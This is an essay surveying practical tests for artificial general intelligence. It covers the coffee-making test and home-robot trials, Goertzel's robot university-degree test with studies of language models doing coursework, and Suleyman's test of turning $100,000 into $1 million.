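Nobody appears to have published a run of the full protocol, from the doorbell to the served cup. J. Storrs Hall, another of the twelve authors, wrote in the Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?* that no existing robot could come close, including two of the best, Willow Garage's PR2 and the Korean robot maid Mahru-Z. He seems to have been writing around 2010, and expected robots to be usable in another decade and skilful a decade after that.

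Robots make coffee in places that people have set up for them. Fortune (2023) visited BarBot in New York, where a stationary robot called ADAM worked as the barista. ADAM is a narrow system because it never has to look for anything. Human staff cooked the food and served customers in ways the robot couldn't. "We still need humans to support the whole thing," said Lam, who ran the experiment.

Researchers in Edinburgh went further in a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, which the University of Edinburgh (2025) announced that March. Their robotic arm has seven joints and follows spoken or written instructions. According to The Engineer, it searches a kitchen for a mug and works out how to open drawers whose mechanisms it has never encountered. It then mixes ground coffee and water in a set ratio. This covers a good part of the protocol's third stage, but it doesn't reach the fourth because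 the fixed ratio gives every drinker the same coffee.

Memo, a wheeled robot from the company Sunday Robotics, has shown more skill with the equipment. Jacobs's *The age of household robots might finally be here* describes how, in a kitchen in Mountain View, California, Memo filled the filter holder of an espresso machine, pressed down the grounds with controlled force, locked the holder in place, set down a cup, started the machine and delivered the espresso. The company trains Memo on recordings from people who do chores in sensor-equipped gloves that match the robot's hands. A single success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere above 5%, and that bound applies only to this kitchen.

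Operating an unfamiliar coffee machine is a separate difficulty. Mehr News' *روباتی که «یاد می گیرد» چگونه از قهوه ساز استفاده کند* ("The robot that 'learns' how to use a coffee maker") describes a Cornell University robot that could operate a coffee machine it had not seen before, using an online database of the movements other robots had made in similar tasks. But when Rivière and Denain surveyed household robots in February 2026, they found very little interaction with kitchen appliances other than dishwashers. Their other example was a robot closing a microwave. They considered adapting to a new appliance's controls an unsolved problem, even for the companies whose robots did best in new homes. They put cooking simple meals in their lowest category, "early research stage", because robots had shown individual skills such as making an omelet but had never attempted complete recipes like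 pasta or salad.

In September 2026 a team from Stanford University and the California Institute of Technology came closer to the coffee test's search for supplies. Their system, HomeBody, lets GPT-6 Astra direct a G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall made by the Chinese company Unitree. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* ("This AI robot tidies a strange kitchen") explains how it works. The robot first explores the room, with Astra deciding where it should look. The system builds a simulated copy of the kitchen from camera images and laser scans, so that it can keep track of things that are out of sight. Astra then chooses from five skills, such as grasping and opening a drawer, while a laptop calculates the movements. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another grip or position, then reports the problem to Astra, which changes the plan.

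HomeBody collected bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons in a kitchen it had never seen. In another task, it found someone's tablets in a drawer. It has not yet brewed coffee. The team has shown only these two tasks, both in one laboratory kitchen, and reports that the robot stands still while it waits for Astra's output and that its finger motors overheat.

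A machine can also fail the coffee test for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Adams and colleagues expected coordination and general learning to be the main obstacles. HomeBody plans with a language model that OpenAI sells mainly for operating computers, and some of the remaining problems are with the robot's fingers. An artificial general intelligence with poor hands would fail the test, so failing is weaker evidence about a machine's intelligence than passing.

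### Homes the robot has never seen

Transfer to new homes is what distinguishes Wozniak's robot from ADAM, and two companies have measured it in some detail.

Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, tested its model π0.5 in three real homes that were not in its training data. In each home, a two-armed robot on a wheeled base received a simple command, such as to put the dishes in the sink, and the model chose the steps itself. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. *π0.5* (2025) reports consistent success over ten trials per task, but the scoring gave partial credit, so putting half of the dishes in the sink counted as roughly 50%. A robot that always moved half of the dishes and never finished the task would get the same score as one that moved them all in half of its trials. Wozniak's test requires a finished cup of coffee, so this measure would overstate progress on it.

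The company also varied the number of places the training data came from, between 3 and 104. Performance generally improved with more places, and with 104 the model did about as well as a control model trained in the test homes. To reach that level, it also needed data from other kinds of robot and from laboratories, as well as about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots. The failures involved unfamiliar drawer handles, cabinets that were physically hard to open, and an arm that blocked the camera's view of a spill, all problems that a coffee-making robot would face immediately.

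On 17 September 2026, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published the results of a larger and stricter trial. It took its Helix 2.5 model to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and gave it three chores: tidying a living room, folding towels and making a bed. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026) describes the rules, which include much of what the coffee protocol lacks.

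- The company fixed the pass criteria before it began. A towel, for example, had to end up with its four corners within an inch of each other.
- Each task had a time limit: three minutes per towel, one minute per toy.
- Only a completed task counted, and any human intervention for safety made the attempt a failure.
- The towels, toys and bedding had not appeared in the data that taught the robot the tasks. An AI model checked this, and people reviewed the check.
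- The company used one fixed version of the model per task and did not adjust it between homes.

The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, according to Levi's column in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении* ("Figure's approach is built on pre-training"). If the attempts were independent, the true rate would lie between about 52% and 61%. But the robot made an average of 14 attempts per home, so they weren't independent, and the real uncertainty is larger. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that these are the company's own figures and that nobody has peer-reviewed them.

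None of the three chores involved coffee. The company had rented the homes, as Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and had its robot examined on housework door to door") explains, so no householder answered the door, and the robot didn't have to deal with a householder's questions or preferences. The coffee protocol also has more consecutive stages. A robot that completed each of the five stages 90% of the time, and couldn't recover from a mistake, would serve coffee in 59% of houses. To reach 90% overall, it would need about 98% at every stage.

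The trial also bears on whether a narrow system could pass. Figure first trained Helix 2.5 on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday activities, and then trained it further on each chore in other places. An otherwise identical model trained without the videos succeeded only 9% of the time, so Adams and colleagues were right that broad learning is the practical route into unfamiliar homes. But Figure still had to teach each chore separately. A company could presumably add coffee in the same way, with data from enough kitchens, and its robot could then pass Wozniak's test but be unable to wash the cup until its developers trained it again. Adams and colleagues criticized Watson for much the same limitation.

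Apple has published a higher success rate for its HALO system, which was trained in 1,000 virtual homes. It reached 91% in real interiors that were new to the robot, according to Spider's Web's *Apple umieścił Maca Mini w chińskim robocie. Wyleczył domowe maszyny ze ślepoty* (2026) ("Apple put a Mac Mini in a Chinese robot and cured household machines of blindness"). This doesn't show that HALO is better than Helix 2.5, because a success rate depends on the chore and what counts as a pass, and companies don't yet use a common standard for either.

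Towel folding gives an idea of how much the setting matters. Rivière and Denain report that robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. The towels were uniform and the work was the same all day. By contrast, in December 2026 *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still treated a robot folding a single towel as news, and called the task one of the trickiest for robots so far.

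### Robots on sale and the people who steer them

People in the United States can already order a household humanoid robot, NEO, from the American-Norwegian company 1X, which opened orders in October 2025. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month, with US deliveries to begin in 2026 and other countries to follow from 2027. These are the company's plans and don't show that many homes have a NEO.

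At first, 1X blocks NEO from all cooking. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* ("Ironing, watering and cleaning") reports that the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic chores alone. For anything the robot hasn't learned, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States, wearing a virtual-reality headset, sees through its cameras and moves its body. The rings on its head change colour while someone is connected. The sessions also produce training data, so the robot should need less help the next time.

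In an early trial for journalists, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was steering it the whole time, so its slowness and clumsiness support the suspicion that hardware accounts for part of the gap.

1X is open about its remote staff, but other companies have been less so. SMARTmania recalls that Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests at an event in October 2024 while people controlled some of their actions, which Elon Musk didn't mention on stage. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos by robot makers on 28 October 2026. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting on its own. One was partly labelled, five gave no indication, and the last had no captions to check. Token Runner is a little-known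 site and ten videos is a small sample, but anyone can repeat the check.

A video therefore can't prove that a robot has passed the coffee test. Judges would need to inspect the robot's network connection, or at least have a witness wherever the company's operators work. Cutting the connection would be simpler, but it would exclude systems like HomeBody, whose planning runs on OpenAI's servers without human involvement. A fair rule would let the robot contact other machines but no people except the householder. It would also have to cover cases where an operator takes over to prevent an accident. Figure's rule, which counts the attempt as a failure, would do.

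### The flat-pack furniture test

Lists of tests for general intelligence often include a related task, in which a machine unpacks flat-pack furniture, reads the instructions and assembles it correctly. The result is easier to judge than a cup of coffee, because taste isn't a factor and the manual shows what the finished piece should look like.

A narrow system can easily meet a loosely worded test. In 2018 researchers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had a pair of industrial robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, including the time needed to plan the movements. The researchers had programmed the order of the steps for that chair rather than having the robot read the manual, and they would have had to do it again for a different chair.

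Rivière and Denain wrote a version that closes this gap. The robot must assemble a piece of furniture comparable to IKEA's NORDKISA dressing table, a model it was not trained on, in at most four times the time an average person needs, and the result must be sound enough for normal use. They don't say how many pieces it must assemble, so a robot could still pass with one lucky success. The best attempt they found, by a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, was far from passing. The robot positioned one type of plank while a person did all the screwing, and the last plank had special handles for it to hold. Rivière and Denain classify both this task and cooking as "early research stage". One of the forecasting questions about AGI includes a similar task, assembling a model car from a kit.

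## Goertzel's robot college student test

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who co-wrote the coffee protocol, also proposed a test that would take a machine years instead of minutes. He would accept that people had created an artificial general intelligence once a robot could "enrol in a human university and take classes in the same way as humans" and then graduate. MIRI quotes the sentence with a few bracketed edits and credits it only to "Goertzel (2012)". It appears to come from *What counts as a conscious thinking machine?*, a short article he wrote for *New Scientist* in September 2012. Muehlhauser thought the test was probably harder than making coffee and easier than Nilsson's employment test.

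### Earlier and later versions

Goertzel had been working towards the idea since at least 2008, when he proposed "Online School Tests" in *AGI Intelligence Testing* (Goertzel, 2008). These would measure how well a machine did in existing online courses. He was more interested at the time in a preschool for machines, which Bugaj and Goertzel (2009) described in *AGI Preschool*. They also discussed what more advanced schooling its graduates might need. The college test had its name by June 2011, when Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, described it as passing university while "being judged exactly the same way a human student would".

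In *CogPrime Overview* (October 2012), Goertzel split the test in two. In the Online University Test, a machine attends an online university as a human student would and graduates. In the Physical University Test, it controls a robot to do the same at an ordinary university. He listed both among practical goals that could plausibly characterise human-level AGI.

Later summaries blur this distinction. Wikipedia replaced the robot with a "machine" that takes the same classes as people, passes them and gets a degree, and added that language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. The Virtual Humans blog (2019) keeps two separate tests, but its online version requires only that the machine take an online course as an ordinary student would, whereas Goertzel's requires a whole degree. A claim that a machine has passed "the college test" could therefore mean that a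 robot earned a degree, that a program earned a degree or that a program completed one course.

### Why Goertzel chose a degree

Goertzel defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited computing resources. Getting a university degree is a complex goal in a fairly complex environment. He also expected people to teach a general intelligence much as they teach children, through both free exploration and instruction, and a degree is a natural end to that education.

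The test also has the practical advantage that universities already have syllabuses, examiners, pass marks and rules about late work. The developer doesn't write the questions or mark the answers. Loebner's organisers never wrote the conditions for their gold medal, but any university could tell a developer what its students must do to graduate.

Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, called a robot's graduation from elementary school or university a relatively straightforward measure of human-level AGI, and considered measures of partial progress much more problematic. In 2011 he and Wigmore offered a possible reason. They imagined a general intelligence that needs ten components that support one another. With eight of them the system is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They also supposed that, for any single task, someone can write a simpler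 specialised program that does it better than six of those components together. Every test of partial progress would then favour the specialised program, even over a system more than halfway to general intelligence.

Goertzel and Wigmore call this hypothesis "tricky cognitive synergy" and admit they have not proved it. It is convenient for researchers with few results to show, and Goertzel was still developing a system of this kind. They say they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of partial progress.

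Progress in language models since then fits the hypothesis poorly. The same model can do moderately well in courses on many subjects, and its successor usually does better in most of them. Goertzel could reply that language models are elaborate narrow systems that will never become general, but then no one can check the hypothesis until someone builds a general intelligence without using language models.

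In an email discussion that Goertzel posted under the article, Russell Wallace gave a simpler explanation. A general system does many different things, so you can learn little about it from a single task, and he recommended a test made of many tasks. A degree partly does this, because a student takes dozens of courses with different teachers. Goertzel has since become more sceptical of any one test. Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* quotes him as doubting that a "single litmus test" for AGI is meaningful, because different systems will do well on different dimensions.

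### Five requirements, and which of them need a body

Goertzel's sentence contains at least five requirements.

1. The university admits the machine on the same terms as its other applicants. This usually involves forms, exam results and perhaps an interview, so a machine can do it without a body.
2. The machine attends classes as people do. On a campus it needs a body that can get to the right room and sit through a lecture. An online student needs only a computer.
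3. It completes the coursework and exams. Most of this is text, and a machine without hands could type its answers if the university allowed it.
4. It does laboratory and group work. A chemistry student has to handle glassware, while a mathematics student may never enter a laboratory. Group work needs social skills more than a body.
5. The university awards the degree. A machine may meet every academic requirement and still not get one if the rules reserve degrees for people.

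A machine that earned an online degree would meet the second requirement on a reasonable reading, since many people study that way. It would also pass the Online University Test exactly as Goertzel wrote it, but it wouldn't satisfy the 2012 sentence if "robot" means a machine with a body. The clearest solution is to report a separate result for each of Goertzel's two university tests.

The choice of subject matters just as much, because a developer who can pick the degree will probably pick an easier one, such as an online degree in mathematics or computing, whereas a nursing degree requires months of practical work with patients. Goertzel's wording allows either, so organisers could draw the subject at random from a university's list after the developer had finished the system.

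### Machines with a place at university

Japan's Todai Robot project was the most serious attempt at the first requirement. The National Institute of Informatics started it in 2011 to pass the entrance exams of the University of Tokyo (Todai). Giant Freakin Robot's *Can An Artificial Intelligence Get Into The University Of Tokyo?* quotes Noriko Arai, the professor who had the idea, as saying that passing the exam was "not really an important research issue". She thought a concrete goal would help researchers compare the best AI with 18-year-old students.

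In 2015 the program scored 511 out of 950 on a mock version of the national entrance exam, compared with a national average of 416, and did especially well in mathematics and history. According to Digital Trends' *Robots can now get into college, surpassing human scores on standardized tests*, the score gave it an 80% chance of a place at 441 private universities and 33 national ones. But it had earned only 54% of the marks, and the University of Tokyo is far more selective than most of those universities.

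The institute gave up the Tokyo goal in 2016, more than five years before its deadline of March 2022. According to an Inside Higher Ed report reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association, the researchers had found limitations that would make it difficult for the program to process some kinds of exam question. The program's 2016 score was also too low for admission, presumably to the University of Tokyo, since its 2015 score was good enough for hundreds of other universities.

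Todai Robot is a good example of a graded measure. Researchers could compare the program's score on each year's exam with the average student's, and the project had a target date for its goal. They could see that they were far from the University of Tokyo's standard, and they said so publicly. But the project covered only the entrance exam and had no plans for the program to attend lectures.

The World (2013) reported that Watson, IBM's quiz-show system, had arrived at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Watson did not have to compete for a place. A headline described it as enrolling in classes, and a fraternity invited it to join. The arrangement was a research collaboration meant to extend Watson's abilities through frequent contact with students and staff, so it was closer to a visiting appointment than to enrolment in a degree course.

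In July 2025 the Shanghai Theatre Academy announced that it had admitted Xueba 01, a humanoid robot, to a four-year doctoral programme in drama and film, where it would study traditional Chinese opera. The same year, the University of Applied Arts Vienna admitted Flynn, an AI system built by two of its students, to study digital art. Flynn reportedly went through the usual application process, with a portfolio and an interview, and its makers pointed out that no written rule required applicants to be human.

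Both announcements are evidence mainly about the first requirement. An art school may have good artistic reasons to admit a machine that could not meet its normal standard, and admission to a famous academy also gives the robot's makers publicity. It is unclear how either student has done since. Xueba 01 can't have met the last requirement yet, because its four-year programme began in autumn 2025 and runs until 2029.

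### Bina48's philosophy course

Bina48 completed a class in the philosophy of love at Notre Dame de Namur University in Belmont, California, in autumn 2017. It is a robotic head and shoulders modelled on a real woman, Bina Rothblatt. Axios' *This robot went to college* reports that the course lasted 16 weeks, that Bina48 had 31 classmates and that it received a grade of "superior quality". It followed the classes over Skype and answered aloud. It also took part in a debate with students from the US Military Academy at West Point about the use of non-lethal weapons in war.

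Bina48's software drew on what the lecturer, William Barry, called "mind files", which held the sort of general knowledge any college student would have, along with information about the course. Barry said that Bina48 could change these files as it learned and didn't simply read from a script.

Barry had known Bina48 for years. According to Hanson Robotics, the company that built the robot, it had been a guest speaker in his classes and said in one of them that it wanted to go to college. He thought his course on robot ethics might have suited it better, but chose the philosophy of love because Bina48 didn't understand love and the students would have to teach it, which they expected to be easy. According to Daily Nous' *Robot Takes Philosophy of Love Course*, Barry reported that Bina48 ended up with "31 different versions of love", and it had 31 classmates.

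That suggests Bina48 was collecting what each student told it. A good human student would have noticed that some of the 31 accounts contradict one another and tried to decide between them, as philosophers do. The grade might still be fair if Barry was marking participation, but Barry taught the course and had also helped the robot's developers prepare it for college. Goertzel and Wigmore wanted an examiner who treats the machine like any other student.

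Bina48 finished only one course, though Axios wrote in a caption that the robot "graduates in the philosophy of love". An American bachelor's degree usually takes 120 credits, or about 40 three-credit courses, so Bina48 completed about 2.5% of a degree.

### Language models in whole courses

Researchers have tested the third requirement much more thoroughly, mostly because they worry about cheating. Three studies gave language models large amounts of real university work.

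Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?*, collected written assessment questions from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on the questions using eight ways of prompting. GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly on average, and at least one of the eight prompts produced a correct answer for 85.1% of them. The 65.8% figure is the better estimate of the model's exam score, because a student using GPT-4 would reach 85.1% only by knowing enough to pick out the correct answer whenever the prompts gave different ones.

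The team also grouped the courses by degree programme and found that the models would already have passed the non-project assessments in many core courses. The questions were all text, so the study doesn't cover laboratory work either.

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, came closest to judging a machine as a university judges its students. They submitted answers written entirely by AI under invented student identities in five modules of a psychology degree at a British university. The markers, who didn't know about the experiment, failed to detect 94% of the submissions and gave them grades that were on average half a grade boundary higher than the real students' grades. The exams were unsupervised, and students could take them at home with any materials they liked, so the study provides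 little evidence of how a machine would do in an exam hall or an oral exam.

In *The Lazy Student's Dream*, Puthumanaillam and Ornik (2025) gave ChatGPT all 115 pieces of assessed work from a semester-long undergraduate course at the University of Illinois in control systems, the engineering of machines that regulate themselves. The work ranged from multiple-choice questions to Python programs and long written analyses. The researchers followed a "minimal effort" rule, passing on the assignments without improving the answers. ChatGPT scored 82.24%, a B, compared with a class average of 84.85%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects.

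These studies suggest that by 2024 or 2025 language models could meet much of the third requirement in subjects assessed through writing, calculation and code. The models tested are well behind those of 2026. However, the studies did not test whether a model could manage its own work. In all three, people chose the model's tasks, gave it the materials and handed in the results. That is a lot of help by the standard of Goertzel's test, because a student has to find out what the assignments are, plan around several deadlines, ask when the instructions are unclear and notice when a lecturer has changed the reading list.

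An AI agent that can use a web browser could now do a good part of this itself on an online course. It can open the learning platform, read the instructions, write an answer and upload it. A proper trial of the Online University Test would give an agent a login and a course catalogue and leave it alone until it graduated or failed. If each credit takes a student about 45 hours of classes and study, a degree takes about 5,400 hours. That is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's measurements become unreliable, but the comparison overstates the difficulty, because the university divides the work into small pieces and sets a deadline for each. Epoch's trial on its own staff's work is more worrying, because the models did worst when they had to pick up a standard from examples, and students have to do that with every new lecturer.

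### What did the machine learn?

Degrees are useful evidence about people partly because students begin without most of what the courses teach. Most control engineering graduates could not have designed a controller four years earlier. A language model has probably been trained on several control textbooks before the first lecture, so it may pass the course without learning anything from it. Nilsson and Goertzel both cared about whether people could teach a machine, which a final mark doesn't measure.

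AI researcher Richard Loosemore raised a related point in the comments on Goertzel and Wigmore's article. He wrote that a system that could make coffee in a stranger's house would interest him only if it had a history of learning the skills involved. Goertzel found the approach sensible but easy to cheat, because a developer could build in the finished ability and program the system to reveal it step by step. Language models have the knowledge from the beginning, so the same problem arises without anyone planning it.

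One solution is to give the same exam before and after the course. Physics teachers often calculate a normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that a class achieves:

$$g = \frac{\text{after} - \text{before}}{100 - \text{before}}$$

A student who goes from 30% to 82% has a gain of 52/70, or about 0.74. A model that scores 80% before the first lecture and also finishes at 82% has a gain of 2/20, or 0.1. Developers could also choose courses on material that didn't exist when they trained the model, such as a new programming language or a law that has just come into force. The gain is unstable when the first score is close to 100%, and a new subject still builds on old ones, but both methods would measure learning better than the final grade does.

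### Seminars, laboratories and group projects

The fourth requirement has the least evidence. The high-school scenario from the AGI Roadmap Workshop covers part of it. Adams and colleagues wanted to assess how the machine approached problems as well as whether it solved them, using measures psychologists have developed for students who direct their own learning. They also proposed surveying its classmates about its social behaviour and measuring whether its presence changed how much they learned.

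The last measure is unusual because a machine could do badly on it by being too capable. If it answered every question within a second, its classmates might stop trying. Universities set group work so that students learn to divide it up and argue about it, so a model that did a whole project overnight would get a good mark but ruin the exercise for everyone else. A test of general intelligence should probably reward a machine for being a good partner.

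Bina48's debate is the only group work among these cases, and Axios does not report its result. The Illinois projects were the closest to laboratory work in that students had to make design decisions without a set method, and they were also ChatGPT's weakest area. The household robot trials are a reasonable guide to physical laboratory work, since a robot that fails 44% of simple chores in a new home is not ready to handle acid near other students.

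### Davis's objection

Ernest Davis objected that examiners who set vocational exams take for granted the abilities people share, and his objection applies to all of the evidence on exams. We can fairly safely conclude that a person who does well on an exam knows the subject. In *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, Davis gives four reasons why he thinks the same conclusion about an AI system is "altogether unreliable".

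Different things are difficult for people and for machines. Davis gives the example of a program that can explain what happens to the particles in a block of iron when it melts, a question from a New York school exam, but can't say whether it's possible to fold a watermelon. Examiners rank questions by difficulty by testing them on students, so the ranking doesn't show which questions are hard for a machine.

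Small changes to a question that a person wouldn't notice can also make a system fail. In one experiment that Davis helped run, an accidental space at the end of a line made the model GPT-3 fail a test it would otherwise have passed.

His third reason is that exams don't test abilities that every candidate has, such as common sense and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. No exam gives marks for writing "I don't know", so candidates lose nothing by guessing confidently, though a confident guess could be dangerous in a hospital.

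Machines sometimes make errors so strange that nobody would think to check for them. If these errors are rare, a short exam will probably miss them. A ten-question exam has about a 1% chance of revealing an error that occurs once in every thousand answers.

Davis was writing before ChatGPT, and several of his examples are out of date, since today's models can deal with watermelons and blank spaces. His general point has lasted better. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that AI systems still have different strengths and weaknesses from people, which makes direct comparisons difficult, and quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton: "We're building alien beings." Goertzel made a similar argument in 2011, when he wrote that people who are good at verbal analogies tend to have many other useful abilities, but the programs that solved such analogies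 at the time had none of them.

A defender of the college test can reply that a degree is much more than a set of exams. A student deals with dozens of teachers who have different habits and ways of asking questions, so a system sensitive to wording would meet wordings that cause it to fail. A student who talks nonsense in a seminar has to answer follow-up questions. Rare errors also have more chances to appear. If a degree involves 600 pieces of assessed work, a fault that affects one in a thousand has a 45% chance of appearing at least once.

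This reply is stronger for the physical version than for the online one. Someone who lives on a campus for four years needs a lot of common sense that no examiner grades, for example to find a class that has changed rooms or to react when a classmate faints. Most online courses consist mainly of readings, recorded lectures and written work, so a machine could earn a degree online without showing much more than the exams already test.

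The reply is also less convincing because universities average marks over many courses. A degree gives a fault time to appear, but a bizarre answer in one essay might lose the student only a few points and leave the degree unaffected. To meet Davis's fourth point, organisers would need to record serious errors and publish them with the marks.

### How a university could run the test

A machine with a 95% chance of passing each of 40 courses, independently of the others, would pass all 40 at the first attempt only 13% of the time. At 99% per course, the figure rises to 67%. Universities usually allow students to retake a course, and one retake each would lift the 95% machine's chance to about 90%. Whether retakes count therefore matters more than a fairly large difference in ability. If the machine is treated like any other student, the university's normal retake rules apply.

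The organisers also need a rule on whether teachers are told which student is the machine. If teachers know, they may be too kind to it or too strict. If they don't, the machine has to pretend to be a person for several years, which adds a Turing test to the degree and deceives its classmates. A reasonable compromise would be to enrol the machine openly but mark its written work anonymously, as many universities already do with exams.

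The test also needs to limit how much developers can help. Human students get help from tutors and friends, but nobody adjusts their brains between semesters. If engineers can retrain the model whenever it fails a module, the degree partly measures the engineers' work. A simple rule would be to freeze the system at enrolment, let it keep notes, and count any later retraining as the start of a new attempt.

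Under these rules, honest judges would agree fairly easily on whether a machine had passed. They could also track its progress by counting credits, though Goertzel's comments on partial progress suggest he would treat that count with caution. The count should cover several subjects, because a machine with 60 credits in mathematics may be no closer to earning 60 in nursing.

The table sets the main cases against the five requirements. "Not tested" means that the case didn't involve that requirement.

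| Requirement | Todai Robot | Bina48 | Xueba 01 and Flynn | Language models in real courses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Score high enough for many universities in 2015, but the team gave up on Tokyo in 2016 | Joined one class, whose lecturer already knew it | Both universities announced a place | Not tested |
| Attending classes | Not tested | 16 weeks by Skype | Unclear | Not tested |
| Coursework and exams | 511 of 950 on a mock entrance exam | "Superior quality" in one course | Unclear | 82.24% in the Illinois course, and above-average grades in the British psychology modules |
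| Laboratory and group work | Not tested | One debate, result unknown | Unclear | Illinois projects were the weakest area, and the Lausanne study left projects out |
| Award of the degree | Not tested | One course out of about 40 | Xueba 01 not due to finish before 2029, Flynn unclear | Not tested |

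## Suleyman's test: turning $100,000 into $1 million

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg and now runs Microsoft's AI division, has proposed a test whose result depends on whether customers buy what the machine sells. He described it in his book *The Coming Wave* and in a July 2023 article, *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023). He would tell the machine to "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months" and give it "just a $100,000 investment" to start with.

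The machine would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and logistics companies, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. People would still approve some steps, open a bank account and sign the contracts, but "the work would all be done by an AI". Bloomberg had described the idea a month earlier, in a passage quoted in Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* (2023). There, the machine finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, writes a listing and sells the product on Amazon or Walmart.com.

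Suleyman's test is for what he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI), the ability to achieve complex goals with little human oversight. He did not offer it as a test for AGI. He wrote that he didn't want to know "whether the machine is intelligent as such", only what it could do in the world. He places ACI between the AI of 2023 and AGI, and expects it long before AGI.

Some reports missed this distinction. Shin (2023), in *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, presented the proposal as a better way to test whether a machine is at least as intelligent as a human. Language Log objected that success at developing products is a poor measure of intelligence, or even of capability, because many capable people would refuse to take part or would be bad at it. Someone in another field could equally define ACI as managing a lawsuit or a home renovation. One reader, Kenny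 Easwaran, answered that the test isn't meant to detect human-level intelligence. Anyone who can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million will soon have a lot of wealth and power, so it is worth knowing whether a machine can.

### From an online shop to any legal gain

Suleyman restated the test on X in January 2026. TelecomLive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the post: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" He called ACI the next big milestone on the way to AGI. The post leaves out the retail platform, the time limit of a few months and the role of people, and adds that the agent must make the money legally.

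Other people had already changed the wording. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* changed the target to a profit of $1 million. In a 2024 speech, the AI commentator Nina Schick allowed six months and didn't mention a shop, according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*. The strictest version is *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events.

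| Version | Target | Time allowed | What people may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, July 2023 | "Make $1 million" on a retail web platform | A few months | Approve steps, open a bank account, sign |
| The Decoder, 2023 | $1 million profit through e-commerce | Not stated | Not stated |
| Schick, 2024 | Convert $100,000 into $1 million | Six months | Not stated |
| Manifold | Net income of $1 million on a retail web platform | 12 months | Acts that the law reserves for people, and work the AI hires them to do |
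| Suleyman, January 2026 | Turn $100,000 into $1 million legally | Not stated | Not stated |

Suleyman's short social media post is not a formal revision of the rules, and he may still have an online shop in mind. But people who know the test only from the post could accept a result that the 2023 article excludes, such as a profit from a lucky share purchase.

The test's difficulty also depends heavily on the time limit. To grow its money tenfold, an agent has to gain about 115% a month for three months, 47% a month for six months or 21% a month for a year. With no limit, it could pass by holding an index fund that returned 7% a year for 34 years.

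In July 2023 Suleyman wrote that something like this "could be as little as two years away". Bloomberg and Shin reported this guess about the earliest date as an expectation that a machine would pass within two years. A Language Log reader suspected that the achievement would always be two years away. By the end of July 2025 there had been no recognised pass. In December 2025, according to the notes for the podcast episode *Moonshots EP 216* (2025), Suleyman expected agents to pass within two years. If those notes are accurate, his estimate moved from mid-2025 to the end of 2027.

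He has made bolder forecasts about other abilities. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025) that same month, he said he was "pretty certain" that the interviewer would be buying Christmas presents with an autonomous agent a year later. Faster, Please!'s *AI's superintelligence gamble* quotes his prediction, made in early 2026, that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks done at a computer. Neither forecast implies that AI would pass his test, because an agent can buy presents without earning the money or draft a law firm's contracts without finding the clients.

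### Sales without profit

"Make $1 million" can refer to sales or to profit. An agent could reach $1 million in sales with no profit by spending the $100,000 on stock, selling it all at cost, and repeating this with the proceeds until it had done ten rounds. To finish in three months it would have to sell out every nine days, which seems achievable for popular goods at cost price. Its developer could then truthfully announce that the agent had made $1 million in sales.

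The same ten rounds would be a real achievement if the agent ended up with $1 million. It would have to earn a return of about 26% in every round, after platform fees, advertising and refunds, and reinvest all of it.

Profit and final balance also give slightly different targets. An agent that turns $100,000 into $1 million has made a profit of $900,000, and would need a final balance of $1.1 million to make a profit of $1 million. Unsold stock is a bigger problem, because an agent with $300,000 in the bank and stock it values at $700,000 hasn't reached the target if nobody wants to buy the stock.

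### A pass by luck

If any legal gain counts, the agent doesn't need a business. It could bet the money in a casino or buy risky financial contracts. Consider an agent that makes only fair bets, on which the average gain is zero, and can't lose more than it has. However it combines these bets, its expected wealth stays at $100,000. Let *p* be its chance of reaching $1 million. Its expected wealth at the end is at least *p* times $1 million, so

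$$p \times 1{,}000{,}000 \le 100{,}000 \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad p \le 0.1$$

An agent with no skill can pass up to 10% of the time by placing a single bet that pays ten times the stake and wins one time in ten. Casinos and exchanges take a cut, so the true figure is somewhat lower.

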